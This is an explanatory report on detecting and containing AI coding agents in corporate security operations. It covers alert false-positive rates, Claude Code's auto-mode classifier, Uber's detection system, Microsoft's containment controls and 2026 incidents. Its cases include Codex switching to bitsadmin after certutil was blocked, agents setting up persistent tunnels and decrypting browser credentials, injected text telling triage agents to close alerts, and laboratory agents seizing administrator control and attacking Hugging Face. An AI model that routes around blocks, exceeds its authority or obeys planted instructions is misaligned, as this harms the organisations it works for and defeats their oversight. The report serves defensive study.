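An investigation that Elastic published shows how far system records can go without the reasons. On 23 July 2026, two separate searches led Elastic's researchers to the same Mac, where a developer was using Claude Code with its permission prompts bypassed. One search had started from the poor reputation of an internet domain, the other from a group of endpoint alerts. Together they showed that programs under Claude Code had done the following:

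- logged in, with a user name and password, to a web application at a temporary public address, and fetched figures on spending
- opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet
- installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart
- checked which related programs were active

No single detection rule covered the whole sequence. One rule detected the connection to a suspicious domain, another detected the background jobs, and a low-priority rule recorded the programs the agent had started. Most of the actions came from shells Claude Code had opened, so a search limited to Claude Code's own process would have missed them. The Mac had also produced alerts since 20 July, mostly about VPN and tunnel software, and Elastic had to decide how much of that earlier activity was part of the same sequence.

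Elastic still couldn't tell whether the activity was an attack. The sequence was consistent with an intruder setting up a way back into the laptop, but also with a developer who had asked the agent to make a private dashboard available from elsewhere. Elastic advises analysts to record both explanations when the evidence supports both. The request typed into Claude Code might have settled the question, but the published evidence covers only processes, files and connections.

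Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a 280-line script that the company uses to log its own staff's AI agents. The script runs from hooks in Cursor and records every tool call. Elastic's endpoint software, already installed on each machine, sends the records to a central store. Elastic has collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or roughly 12,000 per machine. If Sysdig's ratio held there, the same work would have started about 90 million processes.

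CrowdStrike puts both kinds of record in one product. CrowdStrike (2026) says that Falcon Guardian links prompts, tool calls and identities to the programs they run, and that its SIEM then correlates them with identity and cloud data. A single vendor can use the same identifiers throughout, which avoids the ID matching that Van den Daele's queries need. However, the link from prompt to program works only for agents that CrowdStrike supports. CrowdStrike also warns that sending so much data to another company's SIEM can be very expensive. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the volumes at Elastic make the concern believable. Leaving out some records to save money also removes the links that depend on them.

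### Ordinary coding agents that trigger intruder alarms

False alarms from harmless coding agents also make correlation harder. Sophos examined seven days of its Windows endpoint records from June 2026 and counted the machines on which activity started by AI agents had triggered its rules. Among rules that block an action, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the total and those against running suspicious commands for 28.8%. Among rules that only record an action, those for evading defences accounted for 38.5% and those for communicating with an attacker's server for 34.0%.

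These percentages show which rules agents trigger, but not how likely a given agent is to trigger an alert in a week, because Sophos doesn't say how many machines were running agents. Sophos calls the shift "not large yet" and describes the data as a first look.

The credential rule triggered most often, with 42.6% of that group, detects programs that decrypt the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, does this so that an agent can use the browser. Sophos considers the example it examined almost certainly harmless but thinks the detection was justified. In another case, Claude closed the user's browsers, ran a script that opened the credentials stored in them, and listed the entries in Windows' password store. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

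OpenAI's Codex most clearly resembled an intruder. To download the standard Python installer from python.org, it tried `certutil`, a Windows certificate management tool that attackers often misuse to fetch files. Sophos blocked that attempt and several variations over the next ten minutes. Codex then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool known for the same misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. This kind of persistence used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script.

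A correlation engine that looks for shared devices and suspicious sequences could easily group the alerts from those ten minutes into a single incident and label it a multi-stage attack. If the same laptop had also leaked a .env file that afternoon, the real alert would have the same device, user and hour as many false ones.

Sophos has adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that had begun firing on the way agents format PowerShell commands. It expects to tune others but wants some to keep firing, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it. Elastic likewise advises against automatically closing serious alerts just because Claude or Cursor is in the process tree. An exemption for everything Claude Code starts would also cover the shell that read .env and the curl command that sent it out.

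## How often are the alarms wrong, and can analysts keep up?

A security team that keeps applying its intruder-detection rules to coding agents, as Sophos does with some of its rules, accepts some false alarms. The number depends on the detector, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a detector flags. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. Precision, as in the NEXUS tests, is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. A vendor can measure false positives and misses in a laboratory, but it can't promise a customer a particular precision, because that also depends on how often attackers target the customer.

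### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

A hypothetical company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alarm, one day's alarms would take 21 analysts a full eight-hour shift.

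| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Even if the detector caught all 10 malicious calls, precision would rise only to 1%, because it would still flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless call in 111,000.

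### Counting sessions instead of calls

Analysts usually review related alarms together, so the number of sessions with an alarm may matter more than the number of flagged calls. Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 sessions of 20 calls each, and the 10 malicious calls belong to two attacks of five calls each. If the detector's errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one call in each attack, so the SOC will receive both. But the 1,000 false alarms, if scattered at random, would fall in about 990 sessions. Analysts would then have about 992 sessions to review, only two of which contain attacks, and precision would drop to 0.2%.

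Grouping helps more when false alarms cluster. OpenAI's Codex, for example, set off Sophos's rules repeatedly for ten minutes while it tried to download an installer. If each session with false alarms had ten of them, the company would have only 100 false cases a day, and precision by session would be about 2%. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolSafe* that once a prompt injection appears in an agent's history, many guardrail models (models that check an agent's text or actions) also flag the harmless tool calls that follow. A single page containing an injection could therefore cause one true alarm and a string of false ones, all of which belong in the same case.

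The company could also wait for two flagged calls in a session before alerting anyone. If false alarms were scattered randomly, only about nine harmless sessions a day would trigger an alert, along with both attacks, and precision would rise to about 18%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster within sessions, because a task that triggers one is likely to trigger another. The rule would also miss any attack that needs only one malicious call, such as the HR chatbot's email.

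### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff.

Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

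In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted too little evidence that the user had authorised it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not requested.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the agent had to guess how far it could go, and judged the 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them in their version history. Ji and colleagues found that agents often used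 edits to get the same result as a dangerous command.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks with a hidden danger. In one, a user asks the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, and the tool also overwrites a source file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin's command was a false alarm. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so their figures may not match the performance customers get. They were also promoting a rival system, Caper.

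| Test of auto mode | Sample | Harmless actions blocked | Danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff's real work | 10,000 tool calls and 52 overreaching actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 253 actions, 160 of which reached the classifier | 31.9% of those that reached it | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those that reached it |
| Wu and colleagues, hidden dangers | 102 dangerous tasks and 102 safe twins | 3.9% of twins | 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm |

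Ji and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff mostly made ordinary requests, while the outside researchers chose cases that would be hard to judge. A company should expect something like Anthropic's false-positive rate in routine work and much worse results when requests are vague or a tool does more than its name suggests.

Caper's results help explain the errors. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then gives a language model a report of what changed. The same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without that report and 1.0% with it, so the excess blocking was largely due to missing information. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. However, Caper typically takes 3.2 seconds to decide, which exceeds Copilot Studio's one-second limit.

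Anthropic has also paid for outside tests, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, another testing company, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so this test is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

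At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the hypothetical company would have 4,000 wrongly blocked calls a day. That rate is tolerable in auto mode because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task and no analyst gets involved. But a SOC could not handle an alert for every block. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough to block actions but not to raise alerts.

### Detectors that scan tool outputs

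In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors that look for prompt injections in the text an agent receives from its tools. The test used two public collections of agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model or an attack, so all the outputs were harmless and every alarm was false.

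The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. Each task involved three or four outputs on average, so these errors would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated."

Tests on ordinary text would have missed these false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, which are structured database records. The detectors that raised too many false alarms on one set of agent tasks tended to do so on the other. A company can therefore learn a good deal by testing a detector on its own agents' outputs before buying it.

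Detection rates varied much more. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless outputs, then added attacks. PIGuard, which was trained partly on material from the BIPIA collection, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on data resembling agents' tool outputs caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits because a real attacker could adapt to the detector. Even the 1% setting would produce 10,000 false alarms a day at the hypothetical company.

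Tests on a few hundred harmless outputs can't establish the very low false alarm rates that a SOC needs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector that wrongly flags one output in 200 would also flag none of them about one time in five. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

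### What happened at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent detection system that had been running at Uber for over ten months, on more than 7,200 employee computers, and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Software on each laptop collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that coding agents have stored and sends them for analysis every hour. A language model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to an AI agent, which can inspect a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy. Sessions that still look suspicious go to human analysts.

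The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security staff testing its defences. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as when an agent analysed a large body of code.

A precision of 34% is far better than the hypothetical company's 0.9%, but the comparison makes the system look better than it is. Most of the real problems were passwords and keys that employees or agents had exposed, which happens fairly often. Other kinds of attack were very rare, so the overall figure can't show much about how many prompt-injection alerts were right. It also doesn't count attacks the system missed, because the analysts labelled only the sessions that reached them.

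Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Uber, also tested their system on 260 harmless and 42 malicious prepared tasks. It caught 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. LlamaFirewall, a guardrail product from Meta, wrongly flagged 40 of the harmless tasks, and two academic systems flagged 34 and 30. Li and colleagues developed both their system and the benchmark. Liu's test suggests that LlamaFirewall's false alarm rate also depends on which model it uses. Li and colleagues ran it with Meta's Llama Guard 3, while in Liu's test the toolkit's Prompt Guard 2 models flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs.

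The system raised no false alarms on the benchmark, yet 49% of its alerts in actual use were false. These results are compatible because the first is a share of harmless tasks and the second is a share of alerts. If 10 of Uber's 10,000 daily sessions produced alerts and five of those were false, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%. At that rate, a test with 260 harmless tasks would probably produce no false alarms.

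None of the tests described so far covered Defender or the agent products of CrowdStrike and Sysdig. Liu tested only detectors that researchers could download, which excluded commercial services. These products may perform differently from the detectors in the published tests, so a company that uses one has to measure the product's error rates on its own agents.

### How repeated prompts wear people down

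False alarms also make the people who review them less attentive. Anthropic measured this in 1,053 paid testers approving a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

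Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes did no harm, and might have been more careful with their own files. But Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work, while they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They evidently read some of what the agent asks them to approve, but not prompts that are frequent and almost always harmless.

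SOC analysts are better trained than software developers to look for attacks, and doing so is their main task. Still, like a developer, an analyst whose last hundred alerts were all false has reason to skim the next one. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be in a SOC.

Alerts about exposed credentials soon exceeded what Uber's analysts could review by hand. Many also came too late, after the password had already left the company.

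### Reducing the number of alerts

Uber responded by blocking the leaks instead of investigating each one afterwards. It added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that searches each prompt for text that looks like a password or key and, if it finds any, stops the prompt before the agent receives it. The hook uses fixed patterns and a measure of how random a string looks, with no language model. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, and 206 of them were real credentials (97.2% precision).

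The hook can reach 97.2% precision because keys have a recognisable format and leaks are common. Li and colleagues warn that such simple checks fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does or why the agent is using it. The 97.2% also doesn't measure how many credentials the hook missed. Still, a narrow rule that is nearly always right is a good choice for blocking without human review. Trent's *Runtime Protection for Agents* describes the same approach in Microsoft's tool gateway.

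In *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*, Bordeau, Mola and George recommend, as Microsoft does, a trial period without blocking. Their advice is for their own company's product, which uses a language model to judge agents' actions. At the hypothetical company, a single day would produce about 1,000 false alarms, enough to show which rules cause the most. The trial would be much less useful for measuring missed attacks, because only 10 malicious calls would occur that day and nobody would know about the ones the detector missed. The company would have to stage harmless attacks of its own to measure the detection rate.

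Severity levels help analysts open the most important alerts first, but they don't reduce the number of alerts. If the team never reaches the low-severity ones, it has in effect switched them off without deciding to. Checking a random sample of them each week would at least show whether real attacks are among them.

### AI agents that triage alerts

Microsoft and other vendors now offer AI agents that do the initial sorting of alerts, known as triage. According to Business Standard, Microsoft made its Alert Triage Agent generally available on 17 November 2026 as part of Perception, a set of AI agents for security work. Security teams decide which actions need approval, and a person must approve any high-impact action.

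Microsoft says its triage agent classifies alerts as malicious or false alarms and records its reasons and evidence for an analyst to check. It handles only certain types of alert and can learn from analysts' corrections only on alerts about email and collaboration tools. A preview version also covers some alerts about user accounts and cloud services, which Microsoft chose because they are risky and noisy. One example is password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. A company that wants help with alerts about AI agents should check that the product supports them.

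Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* quotes Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, as saying that an AI agent working from raw data would be slow and give "terrible results", which is why Microsoft joins the data from different products beforehand. Uber's benchmark supports her point that an agent needs more than raw alerts. When Li and colleagues stopped their investigating agent from reading tools' source code, the share of attacks the system detected fell from 66.7% to 57.1%.

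The best figures on what a second AI check can achieve come from auto mode, in which a fast filter flags anything doubtful and a slower stage reconsiders only what was flagged. In Anthropic's sample of staff activity, the slower stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate for the overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. If a triage agent did equally well on the hypothetical company's 1,009 alarms, about 47 false ones and 8 of the 9 true ones would remain. Analysts could check those in about nine hours instead of 168, but the company would miss one more malicious call a day.

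Uber's initial screening involves a similar trade-off. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent every benchmark task to the investigating agent, detection rose from 66.7% to 80.5% because the agent caught attacks that the screening had dismissed. However, the system raised two false alarms instead of none and cost 29% more to run. In actual use at Uber, with both AI stages running, about half of the alerts that reached analysts were still false.

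These tests cover AI checks on agents' actions, whereas a triage agent in a SOC has to interpret a wider range of evidence. A high score in another area of security doesn't establish how accurate a triage agent is either. Microsoft reported that one of its new models, working with GPT-5.4, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test of work on software vulnerabilities. A United Nations University blog points out that this score doesn't show that Perception can avoid false positives, and says the most important evidence will likely come from real deployments.

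The main objection to AI triage is that it adds a second system that can make mistakes and that attackers can manipulate. Perception depends on AI agents to supervise other agents, but Gallot herself says in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* that frontier models "cannot be trusted". Microsoft's answer is to surround the models with fixed controls and rules set by the security team.

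An alert about prompt injection may contain the attacker's text, and a triage agent may have to read that text to judge the alert. The attacker could add a line saying the document belongs to an authorised security test and the alert can be closed. The lie would be believable at a company like Uber, where one alert in six came from security tests. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview*, Microsoft has warned of a similar problem, in which a poisoned tool description steers an authorised agent into disclosing data.

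Anthropic protects its classifier by not showing it tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Withholding the same text from a triage agent would do more harm, because that text is often the best evidence of an attack. Li and colleagues also recognise that attackers may try to influence their system. They keep the versions of its models and prompts fixed and repeat their benchmark tests before any change. These tests should catch a model update that makes the system worse, but they may miss a trick that isn't in the benchmark.

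Letting a triage agent raise an alert's priority is therefore safer than letting it close the alert. But if it can't close anything, analysts still have all 1,009 alarms in the queue. A company that lets it close alerts needs to find out what it gets wrong. TechRepublic suggests tracking its false-positive rate, the time analysts spend on review and the share of its recommendations that need correction. Spot checks alone would rarely expose a wrongly closed attack. In the hypothetical case, the agent closes about 954 alerts a day, one of them real, and an analyst who rechecked 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Staged attacks are a better test because the company knows in advance which alerts the agent should keep open.

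## How is an agent contained after an alert, and how long has it taken?

Blocking a tool call stops only that action. After Defender blocks the HR chatbot's email, the hidden instruction is still in the model's context, and the chatbot can still open the salary file. The agent may also try another method, as OpenAI's Codex did when Sophos blocked its download.

Containment means limiting what the agent can do while the security team investigates. It is harder when the agent has already carried out the first action. In the case of the stolen .env file, shutting down the coding agent straight after the theft would not have stopped the attacker from later signing in from his own computer. Analysts would also have had to replace the secret he used, so that the stolen copy no longer worked.

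### Six containment steps

The table lists the main steps from the least to the most disruptive.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Actions that need the lost permission, such as sending email | Everything the agent may still do, including reading poisoned text | Tasks that need the lost permission |
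| Require approval | Selected actions, until a person agrees | Every action that isn't on the list | Tasks that have to wait for an approver |
| End the session | The current conversation and its plan | Programs and scheduled jobs the agent started, and its other sessions | The current task, which the user has to restart |
| Revoke tokens | New access through the agent's current sign-in | Tokens already issued, at services that don't check for revocation | Every task that relies on that sign-in |
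| Disable the agent's identity | All new sign-ins by that agent | Other agents with the same weakness | The work of everyone who uses the agent |
| Isolate the device | The laptop's network traffic | Agents in the cloud, and stolen secrets in use elsewhere | Most of the employee's work |

A security team can narrow an agent's permissions only if they were granted separately. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends separate roles, or separate tools, for reading and writing. If a company has given the HR chatbot one role that covers everything, the security team can only revoke the whole role.

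Read access also carries some risk. An agent reads a web page by sending a request to an address, and an attacker can tell the agent to put stolen data in that address. A coding agent with no write permission could leak a password this way, so the security team needs to restrict the agent's outside connections too.

Microsoft recommends requiring extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges. The agent can still do its other work, but the approval requirement protects the company only against dangerous actions that someone has put on the list.

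A "session" can mean a conversation or a sign-in. Ending the conversation removes the hidden instruction from the model's context but does not undo what the agent has set up. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, programs running under Claude Code had installed background jobs to keep a tunnel open after a restart, and those jobs would have survived the end of the conversation. Entra's "Revoke sessions" command ends the agent's active sign-ins, according to AdminDroid's *Block high risk agents using identity protection*.

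An access token may keep working for a while after an analyst revokes an agent's access. According to Microsoft, Entra checks its conditional access policies when it issues or refreshes a token. Some services also support continuous access evaluation, which lets them react to certain events in near real time. Other services may accept a token until it expires. If Entra issued a one-hour token at 14:00 and an analyst revoked the agent's access at 14:05, such a service could accept the token for another 55 minutes. Revoking access also doesn't disable passwords and keys that the agent has copied, because they work without its sign-in.

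Microsoft also says that most agents reach company data using the identity of a signed-in user. If an analyst has to revoke the user's sign-ins to stop the agent, the user is also locked out until she signs in again.

An agent with its own identity is easier to disable. Microsoft gives analysts several responses to an agent that Entra considers risky. "Disable" prevents the agent from signing in to Entra or any connected application. "Confirm compromise" only raises the agent's risk level to High, which blocks the agent if the company has a policy against high-risk agents. Microsoft supplies a template for that policy, but if the company never set it up, an analyst could confirm a compromise and leave the agent running.

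Two other buttons clear the risk, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Selecting "Confirm safe" instructs Entra to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while selecting "Dismiss risk" lets Entra keep flagging it. If the company's own testers plant a hidden instruction and Entra flags the agent that follows it, an analyst who selects "Confirm safe" could make a real attack of the same kind harder to detect.

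Disabling one agent doesn't always shut the attacker out. Entra creates agent identities from a blueprint. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026), the blueprint holds the sign-in credentials, while each identity holds its own permissions. An attacker who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to use every agent made from it, so the team would have to replace those credentials as well as disable the agent. An earlier Microsoft guide says conditional access covers only the agent identities, so it won't catch the theft at the blueprint.

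Companies can use Microsoft's agent registry to quarantine agents they never approved. Users can no longer find a quarantined agent, and it can't connect to other agents or company resources.

Isolating a laptop cuts off an agent that has no identity of its own, but it also stops the employee using the laptop from working. A company can avoid this by giving agents their own machines. Windows 365 for Agents runs them on virtual PCs in the cloud, and Microsoft says Defender's endpoint sensor can run on each one. Isolating one of these PCs would interrupt the agent's tasks without affecting the employee's laptop. Microsoft Execution Containers confine an agent to part of a computer. Microsoft announced their general availability in early October, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*.

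### Dynamic Agent Risk

Entra's earlier controls for risky agents mostly either allowed or blocked their access. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced features that can restrict an agent to varying degrees. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes three that work together.

Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access it needs for an approved task and removes that access when the task changes or ends. Clubic reports that the agent starts with no permanent permissions and can never have more access than its user.

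Dynamic Agent Risk continuously estimates how dangerous the agent is, using signals from user accounts, data, endpoints, networks, cloud services and the agent's own activity. The estimate depends on what the agent can reach, how much harm it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or the company wanted. It can therefore rise even if the agent's permissions haven't changed.

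Dynamic Conditional Access turns the estimate into restrictions, depending on the company's policy. It can:

- block writing but still allow reading
- reduce the data and resources the agent can reach
- restrict its network connections
- shorten or revoke temporary access
- require human approval
- isolate the agent's runtime environment or stop the agent

In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expense claims encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to expenses. The system removes the agent's permission to approve claims but lets it continue reviewing them. If the risk keeps rising, the system isolates or stops the agent.

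If the instructions turn out to be harmless, the false alarm has only meant that the finance team had to approve some claims itself. The design is weaker against an attack that resembles the agent's job. A hidden instruction to approve one fraudulent claim would not cause any unrelated action, so the estimate might not rise until the claim had been paid. AIRGuard had the same difficulty with attacks that looked compatible with the task.

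An attacker could fake an approval by planting a sentence in a document saying that a manager has already agreed. Clubic reports that Microsoft plans to make human approvals cryptographically verifiable, so such a sentence would not count as one.

Microsoft wants all these controls outside the model. Nadim Abdo, who runs its identity and network access business, writes in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* that a model should not be "its own security authority". But Microsoft's new Guardian Agents investigate changes in risk and can recommend or carry out containment, so a language model may still decide when to apply a fixed control.

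Press coverage of the announcement gives no figures on how often the risk estimate is wrong. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* notes that some of the agent controls were still in limited preview on 18 November, so few customers can have tried the whole system. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports TechCrunch's criticism that the approach is self-serving, because Microsoft wants customers to buy its security tools instead of those from AI laboratories.

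OpenClaw PRISM also tightens its restrictions as its risk score rises, but only within a single agent. Microsoft's version can also change the agent's sign-in and network access. CrowdStrike's kill switch terminates the agent rather than restricting it. Nvidia has launched an Open Agent Safety Platform that isolates agents and can stop them through hardware. Under30CEO reports that more than 100 companies support it, including Microsoft. A hardware stop might still work after an agent has taken over the operating system, but it presumably can't let safe reads continue.

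### How other services learn about the risk

Microsoft's products already exchange signals about agents. *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) explains that Defender assesses whether an attacker has compromised an agent, Entra its sign-ins, and Purview how it handles data. Any of these assessments can lead to a block.

The HR chatbot may also use an outside payroll service. If that service accepted the chatbot's sign-in at nine o'clock, it has no indication of a problem at ten unless it gets a message from the company's identity provider, the system that manages the company's accounts and sign-ins.

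The Shared Signals Framework is an open standard for such messages, published by the OpenID Foundation. The identity provider is the transmitter and the payroll service is the receiver. The receiver sets up a stream and chooses which kinds of event to receive. When one occurs, the transmitter sends a signed message, called a security event token, that identifies the account, session or device concerned. The receiver checks the signature and decides how to respond.

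Two companion standards define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers changes during a session, such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets the company's rules. The other, RISC, covers changes to the account itself, such as a disabled account or leaked credentials.

In the chatbot's case, the identity provider would send a "session revoked" event, and the payroll service could end the chatbot's session immediately instead of waiting for the token to expire. Both companies have to support the framework and recognise the same identifier for the chatbot. If the chatbot signed in as the employee who asked about parental leave, the event would identify her, and she could lose access to her payslips.

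The framework notifies the payroll service of a change but doesn't make it act. It also can't recall data the chatbot has already sent. Partial restrictions are harder to pass on than a revoked session. An identity provider can report that an account's role has changed, but if the payroll service has no read-only role, it can only allow or block the chatbot.

### Automatic containment and human approval

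The argument for automatic containment is mainly about speed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, recovered records of about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents from 9 to 13 July 2026, or roughly 150 an hour. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. An alert at the start of a long weekend could easily go unanswered for longer than that. AdminDroid makes the same objection to Entra's manual commands, which do nothing until somebody reads the report.

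Scale is another reason. Microsoft believes security staff can't check every warning once a company has thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026).

The main argument against automatic containment is the harm from mistakes. The hypothetical company with a million tool calls a day would have about 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones daily. If each alarm ended a session and took ten minutes of somebody's time, the false ones would waste about 167 working hours a day. If each alarm isolated a laptop for two hours, they could waste 2,000. Containment would be worthwhile only if stopping one attack justified about 111 of these false interruptions. At Uber, where analysts judged a third of the alerts to be real problems, it would have to justify only two.

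Automatic containment also gives attackers a way to cause disruption. Someone could put an obvious injection in a document that many agents read so that the security system shuts the agents down, even if the injection could never steal anything.

Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk". One reason is that the system under attack often decides whether to ask a person. People also approve too readily, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

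Microsoft's playbooks, which are coordinated steps for handling a security task, can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the company has set, but high-impact actions still need the security team's approval, Business Standard reports. Help Net Security similarly says that people keep control of objectives and "consequential decisions".

Neither account lists which steps count as high-impact, and each company decides much of this itself. One company might let the system disable any agent that Entra rates as high-risk, while another might require approval to disable its HR chatbot because a thousand employees use it. The company also can't pass responsibility to the software. Pedro Soares of Microsoft Portugal points out in Dinheiro Vivo's *Agentes a vigiar agentes* that NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, requires a company's management to approve and supervise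 its security measures.

The most sensible way to decide which containment steps software can take without approval is by how easily the company can undo them. Removing an agent's write access for half an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, so software can do it at once and an analyst can review it afterwards. Disabling a shared agent or isolating a laptop should normally need approval. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. If the agent pays suppliers, the company should probably suspend it, because a late payment does less harm than a stolen one.

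This division also affects how much access a Guardian Agent should have. Microsoft's advice to separate reading from writing extends to workflows that both gather evidence and fix problems. The agent that investigates an alert therefore shouldn't have permission to disable accounts, because the evidence it reads may include the attacker's instructions.

### Three incidents with laboratory agents

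Three incidents in 2026 show how long discovery and containment can take. All three involved agents that AI laboratories were training or testing, so these incidents don't show how well Defender or its competitors protect an office. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its released products.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the laboratory found out | When it told others |
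|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July, the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI didn't know either. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company had already received several warnings.

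| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no containment at this point |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
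| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory, the server that supplied the agents with software | Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and revoked their credentials |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems | It began an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials | It recognised the connection and took its first containment measures |

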